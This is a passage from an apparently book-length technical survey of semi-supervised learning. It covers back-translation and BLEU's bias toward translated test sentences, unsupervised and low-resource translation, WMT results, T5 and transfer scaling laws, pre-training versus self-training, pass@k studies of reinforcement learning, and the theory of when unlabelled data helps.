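Several researchers raised a more serious objection to back-translation when they noticed that it improved BLEU mainly on test sentences that were themselves translations. Until 2019, such sentences made up half of a typical WMT test. An English-to-German test, for example, contained English sentences translated from German newspapers, with the original German as the reference. Nobody needs a system to translate these sentences, because the German original already exists. Translated text tends to be simpler and more standardised than other writing. It also resembles the training pairs that back-translation produces, which have translated English on one side and original German on the other.

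Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) confirmed the pattern in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, then asked professional translators to judge the same output without knowing which system had produced it. The table shows how much back-translation changed each score. The human scores are in standard deviations of a judge's ratings.

| Direction | BLEU, original sentences | BLEU, translated sentences | Human score, original | Human score, translated |
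|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −1.4 | +7.6 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +5.7 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +10.1 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| Russian to English | −2.6 | +8.5 | +0.25 | +0.09 |

Back-translation either did not improve BLEU scores on original sentences or slightly lowered them. But the translators judged the output better with back-translation in all four translation directions, and they saw a larger improvement on original sentences than on translated ones.

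BLEU seems to have been at fault. When the source sentence is original, the reference is a translation, with a translation's plainer style. Edunov and colleagues found that back-translation made a system's output more fluent, but sounding more natural than the reference does not raise a BLEU score. They also had professionals translate the references back into the source language, to get translated versions of the original sentences. Both systems' scores improved by about the same amount on these, so back-translation had no special advantage on translated input. All of this evidence comes from Facebook, whose winning entries relied on back-translation, but the judges worked blind, and WMT's own results point the same way. Facebook's English-to-German system ranked sixth by BLEU in 2018 and eighth in 2019, but human judges ranked it first both times.

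### Using text in the source language

Back-translation does not use monolingual text in the source language, but self-training can. An English-to-German system translates English sentences and then trains on the results, much as Noisy Student trains on photographs labelled by a model. This ought to teach the network to repeat its own mistakes.

*Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, a 2019 paper by Junxian He and colleagues, found that self-training can help anyway. With 100,000 English–German pairs, it raised BLEU from 15.6 to 17.5. Most of that gain disappeared when they turned off dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. When they kept dropout on and also deleted, masked and shuffled words in the English input, the score rose to 19.3. Noise probably helps because it forces the network to give similar translations for similar sentences,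 which is the principle behind consistency training.

For English to Nepali, self-training and back-translation each raised the BLEU score from 4.8 to 6.5. Self-training did better on sentences originally written in English (8.9 against 8.2), and back-translation did better on those originally written in Nepali (4.5 against 3.5). Each method beat the other on test sentences that resembled its own unlabelled text, although BLEU may again understate the quality of back-translation on the English originals.

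### Translation with no parallel text

All these methods need some parallel text to train the first system. In 2018, Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Facebook, and separately Mikel Artetxe and colleagues, showed that a network can learn to translate without any parallel text.

A translation system can use one encoder for both languages, with similar starting vectors for words that have the same meaning. This is possible without a dictionary because word vectors form similar patterns in different languages. The vector for "river" is close to the one for "bridge" and far from the one for "yoghurt", and the same holds for the German words "Fluss", "Brücke" and "Joghurt". A program can therefore rotate one set of vectors until it roughly fits the other. Related languages also share many names, numbers and word pieces, which can serve as fixed points for matching the two sets.

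**Denoising** trains the network to repair damaged sentences in both German and English, so its decoder learns to write both languages well. BART was later trained in much the same way, but in one language.

In repeated back-translation, the network at first translates little better than word for word. It turns "Der Fluss hat die Brücke beschädigt" into something like "The river has the bridge damaged", then trains to recover the original German from that output. It does the same with English sentences. Each direction produces the inputs for the other, so as one improves, the other gets better training material.

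For a network that translates between languages A and B, the loss adds up the two exercises in both languages:

loss = −ln p(a | noisy a) − ln p(b | noisy b) − ln p(a | b̂) − ln p(b | â)

Here a and b are real sentences, b̂ is the network's current translation of a, and â is its current translation of b. The correct answer in all four terms is real text. Without the shared representations, though, the network could satisfy the formula by turning each sentence into an unrelated one from which it can recover the original.

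Starting the network from better representations raised scores substantially. Facebook's XLM, from 2019, applied BERT's masked prediction to text in several languages and used the result to initialise both the encoder and the decoder. German-to-English translation without parallel text then scored 34.3 BLEU, compared with 27.3 using only pre-trained word vectors and 15.3 using random starting weights. MASS, which is pre-trained to restore a hidden half of each sentence, reached 35.2 for German to English and 37.5 for English to French, where the 2018 system had scored 28.1. Facebook's *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* reports 42.9 on the same French test with 35.7 million parallel pairs, and 45.6 after adding back-translation.

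Pre-training also helps when parallel text is available, but some of its benefit overlaps with that of back-translation. For Romanian to English, a network trained on parallel text in both directions scored 28.5. Back-translation alone raised this to 34.4, XLM's pre-training alone to 35.6, and the two together to 38.5. Back-translation therefore added 5.9 points without pre-training but only 2.9 with it, presumably because both methods teach the network to write English.

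### Rich and poor language pairs

mBART, which Facebook published in 2020, pre-trains a whole encoder–decoder network to repair damaged text, as BART does, but in 25 languages at once. Developers then fine-tune it on parallel text. Its results for translation into English show how the benefit depends on the supply of translations:

| Language | Parallel pairs | Without pre-training | With mBART |
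|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Vietnamese | 133,000 | 23.6 | 36.1 |
| Turkish | 207,000 | 12.2 | 22.5 |
| Nepali | 564,000 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 608,000 | 34.0 | 37.8 |

Pre-training helps most when there are one or two hundred thousand translated sentence pairs. With only ten thousand Gujarati pairs, translation remained poor even after pre-training. For English to French, with 41 million pairs, pre-training lowered the score slightly, from 41.4 to 41.0. The monolingual text apparently had nothing to add to that much parallel text.

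Translation without any parallel text works best for languages such as German, French and Romanian, which are related to English and use the same alphabet. These languages already have plenty of parallel text, so the method is least needed there. For Nepali to English, XLM scored 0.5, which is too low to be useful. mBART reached 10.0, helped by pre-training in many languages, but fine-tuning it on parallel text gave 14.5.

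Meta's *No Language Left Behind*, released in 2022, put much of its effort into finding more parallel text. An encoder mapped sentences in many languages to vectors in a shared space, and a program searched the web for pairs whose vectors were close enough that they were probably translations of each other. The search found more than a billion new pairs. The developers also used back-translation and denoising, and paid professionals to translate a few thousand sentences into each of 39 neglected languages. The resulting model, NLLB, covers 200 languages, and its BLEU scores averaged 44% higher than those of earlier systems.

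### Language models take over

General-purpose language models have since overtaken dedicated translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the outside entries in the 2025 contest used such a model, usually after fine-tuning it. Back-translation is still used in these systems, and sixteen teams said they had trained on synthetic data of this or a similar kind.

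Annotators, most of them professional translators or linguists, marked the errors in each passage and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training for the contest, was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. The table shows some of the results for translation from English:

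| Into | Best system | Its score | Human translation | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 82.1 | – |
| Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 84.5 | – |
| Serbian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 |
| Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 89.2 | – |
| Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 | 24.1 |
| Bhojpuri | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 92.6 | 75.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 | – |
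| Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 9.6 | – |

(The NLLB model here is a version with 3.3 billion parameters, not the largest one.)

These results are stronger evidence than the 2019 claims, since the texts were longer and deliberately difficult. But the human translations came from several agencies, and their quality varied. Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, told the trade publication Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable. The contest's translators work under time pressure, get tired, and are not allowed to start from a machine's draft, which many professionals now do.

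Automatic scores are even less reliable. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human evaluators rated it well below the best systems for many of those pairs. Its developers had used two automatic metrics in training, both closely related to ones in the ranking, so it had probably learned to produce translations that score well on them.

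For 2026, WMT planned to have people directly compare the output of different systems, covering nearly all entries. According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators for that contest marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and rated about half of the errors major. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found machines more accurate than the human reference, but the ranking of the systems depended on the scoring method.

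Teams entering WMT still generate many candidate translations and choose among them, as Facebook did in 2019. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) have a language model refine its translation repeatedly, then use language models to compare the candidates two at a time and vote. These votes replace the forward, backward and fluency scores that Facebook used.

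### What parallel text still adds

Language models learn to translate partly from translations in their training text. Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues at Google found in 2023 that the text used to train PaLM, an earlier Google model, contained more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in at least 44 languages. Web crawling had picked them up by accident, as it did the "TL;DR" summaries from which GPT-2 learned.

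Training specifically for translation also makes small models competitive. Algharb, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at translating into Chinese, has 14 billion parameters. For Icelandic, TowerPlus-9B, a model tuned for translation, scored 57.4, while Gemma-3-12B, a larger general model, scored 16.5. The two models differ in other ways, but a 41-point gap is hard to explain without the tuning.

Results are uneven for languages with little text of any kind. Translations into Bhojpuri, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, scored very well. Those into Maasai scored so badly that Kocmi and colleagues call them largely unusable, and note that systems often wrote Swahili instead. However, the professional human translation also scored below 10, and the annotators' scores hardly agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.17, against 0.85 for Bhojpuri), so the low Maasai scores may be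 due as much to the evaluation as to the systems. Models asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write standard Arabic, which dominates written text.

Developers keep adding languages to translation systems. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) presents an open system for a language of the Amazon and cites *Omnilingual MT*, which covers 1,600 languages. Back-translation can help such languages, but mostly in one direction. In *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019), adding monolingual text raised the score from 26.3 to 35.2 for translation into English, but only from 36.9 to 39.4 for translation into Myanmar (Burmese), probably because good English text is much easier to find. *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020) reports less monolingual than parallel text for Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, which is the reverse of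 the usual proportions. The team had to add the Inuktitut half of the translated pairs to train a language model at all.

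## How many labels can unlabelled data replace?

mBART's pre-training greatly improved translation for some language pairs with little parallel text, but not for English to French, which had plenty. Other experiments put very different values on unlabelled data. On one task ELMo needed about a tenth of the usual labels, while UDA matched a record on film reviews with 20 labels instead of 25,000. These figures are hard to compare because the networks, tasks and baselines all differed. Google's T5 allows a fairer comparison, since its developers trained one network on many kinds of task, with and without unlabelled text.

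### One network on seven benchmarks

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) treats every task as turning one text into another. The input starts with a short instruction, such as "translate English to German:", and the network writes the translation. For an entailment question it writes a label such as "entailment", and to rate how similar two sentences are it writes a number such as "2.6". An output that matches no possible answer, such as "hamburger", counts as wrong. Because every answer is text, one encoder–decoder network can use the same loss and training procedure for every task.

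The baseline network has 220 million parameters. The developers first trained it to fill gaps in about 34 billion tokens of English web pages, then fine-tuned it on each benchmark. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights on the labelled examples alone, for the same number of steps as the fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Labelled training examples (approximate) | Labels only | With pre-training | Difference |
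|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (exact match) | 88,000 | 50.31 | 80.88 | 30.57 |
| SuperGLUE (average) | 250 to 100,000 per task | 53.04 | 71.36 | 18.32 |
| GLUE (average) | 2,500 to 393,000 per task | 66.22 | 83.28 | 17.06 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 600,000 | 24.04 | 27.65 | 3.61 |
| CNN/DailyMail (ROUGE-2) | 290,000 | 17.60 | 19.24 | 1.64 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 4.5 million | 25.86 | 26.98 | 1.12 |
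| English to French (BLEU) | 40 million | 39.77 | 39.82 | 0.05 |

The three translation tasks are scored on the same scale, and the benefit falls steadily across them as the number of translated sentences grows. For French, the benefit is smaller than the normal variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.09). Raffel and colleagues included French to see what happens when labels are plentiful.

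The number of labels predicts the gain from unlabelled data less well across different kinds of task. SQuAD gained the most, although it has far more labelled examples than most GLUE tasks. One likely reason is that a SQuAD label only marks a few words of a passage, whereas each translation pair gives the network a whole sentence to predict. The tasks are also scored on different scales. On CNN/DailyMail, copying an article's first three sentences scores about 17.6, no worse than the network trained on labels alone, and the best systems of 2019 reached only about 21.5, so a gain of 1.64 is larger than it looks.

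The comparison favours pre-training in one respect, because the pre-trained network had three times as many training steps in total. For the small tasks, extra steps on the same labels would probably have added little, because a network soon memorises a few thousand examples and the developers used the best version saved during training.

### More text, more parameters and no translation record

The first 34 billion tokens raised the baseline's scores far more than the next trillion or so. When Raffel and colleagues trained it on about 1 trillion tokens, its score rose by another 1.5 points on GLUE, 2.1 on SQuAD and 2.5 on SuperGLUE. Similarly, ten times as much text had added less than half a point to RoBERTa's score. Improvements in T5's method added about as much as its extra tokens had. These improvements included mixing labelled tasks into the pre-training, so T5's records don't come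 from unlabelled text alone.

Size contributed more. On SuperGLUE, the final 220-million-parameter model scored 76.2 and the 11-billion-parameter one 88.9. The largest model set records on 18 of 24 tasks, but on none of the three translation tasks. It scored 32.1 for German against an earlier 33.8, and 43.4 for French against 43.8. (The paper also lists an earlier record of 38.5 for English to Romanian, but that appears to be XLM's score for the opposite direction.)

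Raffel and colleagues say they were "disappointed" by this, and suggest that their English-only text was part of the reason. Most of the best earlier systems used back-translation, which trains the network on real text in the target language. The Romanian scores support their explanation. Increasing the model from 60 million to 11 billion parameters raised the SuperGLUE score by more than 25 points but the Romanian score by only 1.3, from 26.8 to 28.1. The English web pages could help a model interpret the sentence it was translating, but not write good Romanian.

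### An exchange rate, measured in computer code

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried to express the value of pre-training as an amount of data. They trained Transformers of many sizes at OpenAI to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, and others had first learned to predict ordinary text. For each pre-trained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from a random start. When Python was scarce, the answer followed a simple formula:

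D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

D_T is the extra Python that pre-training was worth, D_F is the Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For pre-training on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Because α is well below 1, the value of pre-training grows much more slowly than the fine-tuning data. For a model with 40 million parameters, the formula gives:

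| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | What pre-training is worth (characters) | Total as a multiple of the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 480 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 73 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 12 |

When a developer has a hundred times as much Python, pre-training is worth 2.3 times as many characters, but it multiplies the developer's own data by 12 instead of 480. These figures are rough. For the first row, Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 from their measured curves, twice what the formula gives.

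Pre-training on the same text replaces 2.4 times as much Python when the model has ten times as many parameters. More relevant pre-training data also helps. When half of the data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the first row of the table, this increases the Python replaced by pre-training from 142 million characters to about 545 million.

Pre-training even harmed models with about a million parameters when they had more than 100 million characters of Python to train on. These models did better when they started from random weights. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", meaning that the pre-trained weights may have become too rigid to adapt. They didn't try to fix it by adjusting the training, and larger models might behave differently.

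*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a different formula, for a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

loss = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pre-training, f the amount of fine-tuning data, and E the part of the loss that no training can remove. A, α and β are constants, unrelated to the ones above. The "transfer gap" G remains however large p becomes, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce its effect. Unlabelled data can replace almost all the fine-tuning data if G is small, but a developer has to collect examples of the task if G is large, as one would expect when the pre-training and fine-tuning text are very different.

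Neither formula counts human labels, since predicting Python needs none. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) give a small example that does involve human labels in *Task-adaptive Pre-training and Self-training are Complementary for Natural Language Understanding*. They took the 67,000 sentences of GLUE's film-review task without their labels and trained BERT to predict masked words in them (task-adaptive pre-training). They then used the same sentences for self-training.

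With 67 labels, adding unlabelled sentences raised accuracy from 72.0% to 85.7%. BERT needed 673 labels to reach 87.3% without the extra sentences, so the sentences replaced somewhat less than nine tenths of the labels. With all 673 labels, adding them raised accuracy by only 2.1 points. Unlabelled text would have appeared to replace more labels if the comparison had been with a network with random weights, but anyone who can download BERT already benefits from the text it was originally trained on.

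### Do the gains from pre-training and self-training add up?

Pre-training and self-training might extract the same information from unlabelled data, in which case combining them would help little. The evidence from vision differs from the evidence from language, partly because researchers have used each term for different methods.

Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, tested both on COCO, a set of 118,000 training photographs in which people have drawn a box around every object. ImageNet supplied the additional pictures. For pre-training, the network learned to classify ImageNet's pictures using their labels. For self-training, the researchers discarded those labels, and a teacher trained on COCO drew its own boxes on the pictures for a student to learn from. The table gives average precision out of 100, with the strongest data augmentation:

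| Share of COCO's labels | Random start | Pre-training | Self-training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 41.4 | 40.5 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 |

Pre-training helped when labels were scarce but could hurt when they were plentiful. Stronger augmentation also made pre-training less useful. With all the labels, pre-training added 0.3 points when augmentation was limited to simple cropping and flipping, but lowered the score by 0.7 to 1.0 points when augmentation was stronger. Self-training helped in every case.

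Zoph and colleagues describe the gains from pre-training and self-training as additive. With 20% of the labels, the two methods together added 5.3 points, nearly the sum of their separate gains of 2.6 and 3.4. With all the labels, the effects still added up, but pre-training lowered the score by a point. Self-training added 1.3 points whether or not the network was pre-trained, so it worked best alone.

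Most of this experiment concerns pre-training with labels, but one smaller test used SimCLR so that pre-training and self-training both had the same ImageNet pictures without labels. On the full COCO set, SimCLR lowered the score from 41.1 to 40.4, the same drop as pre-training with labels, while self-training raised it to 41.9. Zoph and colleagues suspect that pre-training fails to adapt to the task. A network can classify a picture of a dog without tracking where the dog is, but a detector needs the dog's position, which the teacher's boxes provide in self-training.

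For small datasets, pre-training was still essential. On PASCAL, a segmentation test with about 1,500 labelled training pictures, the score was 41.5 without it, while pre-trained networks scored 85 or more before any self-training. Pre-training also made later training between 1.3 and 8 times as fast.

On PASCAL, a teacher's pseudo-labels also worked better than less careful human labels. The dataset comes with 9,000 further pictures that people labelled less carefully than the rest. Under strong augmentation, adding those pictures with their human labels lowered a network's score from 85.2 to 84.8, while adding them with the teacher's pseudo-labels raised it to 86.7.

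Language models start from much stronger pre-training. In *Self-training Improves Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Grave and colleagues (2020) tested whether self-training could still improve RoBERTa. They searched a collection of up to five billion web sentences for sentences similar to a task's training examples. They used a fine-tuned RoBERTa to label the results, then trained a second RoBERTa on the sentences with the highest-confidence labels. The average score over six tasks rose from 87.4 to 88.6. With only 20 labelled examples per class, it rose from 72.0 to 75.5.

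The gain varied considerably between tasks. The score rose from 96.5 to 96.7 on the film-review task, which had 67,000 labels, and from 84.6 to 87.7 on recognising insults in online comments, which had about 4,000.

When Du and colleagues instead used the retrieved sentences for more masked prediction, the average fell to 86.2. This seems to contradict the results of Li and colleagues and the UDA experiments, where further pre-training on film reviews helped a great deal. Du and colleagues point out that RoBERTa had already learned from much more text than BERT, and that their retrieved sentences only roughly matched each task. The other two teams used text from the task itself.

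Li and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether the gains add up. They kept 1% of the labels for each of six language tasks and measured each method alone and in combination, with BERT-base:

| Task | Fine-tuning only | Gain from task-adaptive pre-training | Gain from self-training | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 87.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 79.1 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
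| Entailment (MNLI) | 57.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 71.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Finding names (CoNLL 2003) | 78.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Details mentioned in a dialogue (MultiWOZ) | 75.6 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

On average, the separate gains are 2.2 and 1.5 points, and the combined gain is 3.6, close to their sum. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so the near-perfect sums in some rows are partly luck, but the gains roughly add up for BERT-large too.

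The order of the steps matters because self-training depends on its first pseudo-labels. With 67 labelled reviews, a network pre-trained on the task's sentences reached 84.5% accuracy after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues started a student from the same pre-trained weights but took its pseudo-labels from an ordinary BERT, which was only 72.0% accurate. The student reached 75.4%, because the poor pseudo-labels cancelled most of the potential gain from the better starting weights.

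Wang, Lin and Lin (2024), by contrast, conclude in *A Comparative Study of Pre-training and Self-training* that self-training adds nothing to pre-training and fine-tuning. On IMDb's film reviews, accuracy was 83.9% for a network trained on labels alone, 85.6% with self-training, 88.8% with pre-training and 85.5% with both. Most of their disagreement with Du and colleagues comes from the student's starting weights. Wang, Lin and Lin reset the student to random weights in every round, to stop errors from accumulating, so a pre-trained teacher could pass on only its labels. Du and colleagues started the student from RoBERTa's weights, as a developer normally would.

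### How much does reinforcement learning add?

Since 2025, the best results in mathematics and programming have come from models trained with reinforcement learning after pre-training. Shao and colleagues got large gains from random rewards, which suggests that the models already had some of the ability before reinforcement learning.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model's pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success is

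1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, meaning one that has only been through pre-training, solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its chance of solving each problem at least once is 1% in one attempt (pass@1) and 92% in 256 attempts (pass@256). Reinforcement learning then raises the success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers it on the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, which makes the model far more useful, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

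Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than the trained model with 128 attempts each. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

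Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read one base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. A model is also unlikely to pass all the tests for a programming problem by guessing.

Fine-tuning on another model's solutions had a different effect. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Worked solutions are a rich kind of label, and these evidently contained methods that the small model lacked.

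*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. After reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29 school problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model also solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In a separate run, short training mainly taught a model to put its answer in the right format, but 2,000 more steps raised its accuracy, measured regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

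The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, the 2025 paper *ProRL*, also relies on longer training. According to its summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the idea in a setting small enough to inspect completely. They pre-trained a Transformer on single steps of a symbol puzzle, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder puzzles, writing out every step would have exceeded that limit. The pre-trained model solved 17.5% of 80 such puzzles in 1,024 attempts, and none of the hardest 32. After reinforcement learning, it reliably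 solved hard puzzles within 16 attempts.

It did this by merging steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, which fits the claim that short training can miss such gains. But every shortcut combined steps from pre-training, and how often the model found them depended on how the pre-training data had been arranged. The puzzles were also hard only because of the length limit, so with more room the base model might have solved some of them without shortcuts.

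Ordinary reinforcement learning has an obvious weakness on problems that a model never solves. In the usual method, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt counts according to how its reward compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of eight attempts is right, it gets an advantage of 2.6 and the others get −0.4, so training favours the successful solution. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A solution that the base model finds once in a thousand attempts will appear in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

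Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way around this. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method needed very few worked solutions, but they came from another model, as in Yue and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

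In *Select and Improve* (2026), some models learned from labelled examples to work forwards from the start of a problem, some to work backwards from the goal, and some to do either. Through reinforcement learning, the models that could do either learned to choose the right direction for each problem. Models that had learned only one direction never acquired the other.

Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new therefore seems to depend on the starting model. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes three situations. A model may already find complete solutions occasionally, in which case training makes them common. It may be able to do every step but hardly ever combine them correctly, or it may be unable to do some of the steps. In Qu's experiments with three small models, a model that could do every step still failed to improve if no complete solution turned up during training,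 but it began to improve when given a modest number of worked examples.

These results don't show what percentage of a recent record comes from pre-training. Reinforcement learning clearly raises one-attempt scores a great deal, and in practice a model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. But in Yue and colleagues' tests, the base model's pass@256 was still more than 40 points above the trained model's pass@1, so pre-training had put many problems within reach that the trained model still couldn't solve reliably. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, though, and developers of the leading models of 2026 may have used reinforcement learning for long enough to take them well beyond their base models.

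Developers can also add a stage between the two, called mid-training, in which the model continues to learn from text chosen for the skills it will need. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compares the options with a fixed amount of computation. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning could extend a skill to another kind of setting only if the model had seen that setting in pre-training, though a little exposure was enough.

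## Why does unlabelled data help, and where has it failed to?

Unlabelled data helped at least a little in most of the experiments so far, though it isn't obvious that it should. Unlabelled inputs are useful only if something connects them to the answers. For example, ten million photographs of pets can help a program learn to tell cats from dogs, but not to tell which pictures the owners took on a Tuesday. Theorists have been trying for decades to say what that connection must be.

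### Two species on a line

Suppose a biologist wants to sort birds into two equally common species by wing length. In species A, wing lengths follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve centred on 60 mm, with a standard deviation of 5 mm. In species B, they follow a curve of the same shape centred on 80 mm. The best rule is to split the birds at 70 mm, which still misclassifies 2.3% of them.

The biologist knows none of these figures and has only two labelled birds, an A with a wing of 68 mm and a B with a wing of 84 mm. A cut halfway between them, at 76 mm, misclassifies 10.6% of all birds. Wing lengths from 10,000 unlabelled birds would largely fix this, because they form two humps. A program that fits two bell curves to them will put the centres close to 60 and 80 mm and the cut close to 70 mm. The biologist then needs the labelled birds only to tell which hump is which species.

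Naming the humps takes very few labels. If we use the label of a single randomly chosen bird, we name them wrongly 2.3% of the time. With a majority vote of three birds, the figure falls to 0.15%, and with five, to about 0.01%. Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover analysed this situation in the 1990s. *Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) summarises their result: the error can fall exponentially with the number of labels, provided the overall distribution splits into its component curves in only one way.

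Suppose the biologist has a new task with the same birds. A certain leg ring fits only birds with wings of 80 mm or more, so the true boundary runs through the middle of species B's hump. The 10,000 unlabelled measurements haven't changed, so the program still cuts at 70 mm and misclassifies about 25% of the birds. With only 20 labelled birds, a cut halfway between the closest bird on each side of the boundary would typically misclassify about 2% or 3%. More unlabelled birds can't help, because their measurements are equally consistent with either boundary.

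Semi-supervised methods therefore add an assumption about how inputs and answers are related. Three are common:

- The cluster assumption: examples in the same cluster have the same answer.
- The low-density assumption: the boundary between answers runs through a region where examples are rare.
- The manifold assumption: the examples lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data, and the answer depends on the position along that surface. Photographs of a turning head contain thousands of pixels, for instance, but differ mainly in one angle.

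### How much is guaranteed?

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) showed in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* how little unlabelled data guarantees without such an assumption. They gave the learner complete knowledge of the input distribution, which is more than any finite number of unlabelled examples could provide. That knowledge reduced the number of labels needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor, such as two, for simple rules on a line, such as a single cut, when the input distribution was smooth. They conjectured that the same holds for other kinds of rule.

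They also found that the low-density assumption can mislead even when each cluster belongs to a single class. If the average wing lengths of the two species were only 10 mm apart, the two humps would merge into one, and the best cut would be at its peak, where birds are most common. In another of their examples, one bell curve is twice as wide as the other. The thinnest point between the humps is then too far towards the wide one, and cutting there raises the error from 0.17 to 0.21. (These figures add the error rates of the two classes, so the share of all examples misclassified is half as large.)

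A worst-case result doesn't contradict UDA's success with 20 labelled film reviews, since nobody chose the reviews to defeat the method. Unlabelled data can also help in theory. In *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) proved that knowing the inputs can save an unlimited number of labels when the family of possible rules is rich enough, even without assuming that the answers follow the clusters.

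Singh and colleagues explained some of the conflicting results by comparing the gap between clusters with the spacing of the data. If n points are spread over a square with sides of length 1, the typical distance between neighbours is about n^(−1/2), or 0.2 for 25 labelled points and 0.0001 for 100 million unlabelled ones. Leaving out constants:

- A gap of 0.3 is already visible from the labelled points, so the unlabelled ones add nothing.
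- A gap of 0.01 is visible only with the unlabelled points, and here they help.
- A gap of 0.00001 is too narrow for either set to reveal.

This account explains well why the same method helps on one dataset and not on another. It is much less helpful for photographs, because the spacing between n points in d dimensions is n^(−1/d). A standard photograph has 150,528 dimensions, so 100 million points would be about 0.9999 apart, almost the full width of the space. Either photographs occupy far fewer dimensions, as the manifold assumption says, or neural networks must be doing something other than joining up nearby examples.

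### Does the input cause the answer?

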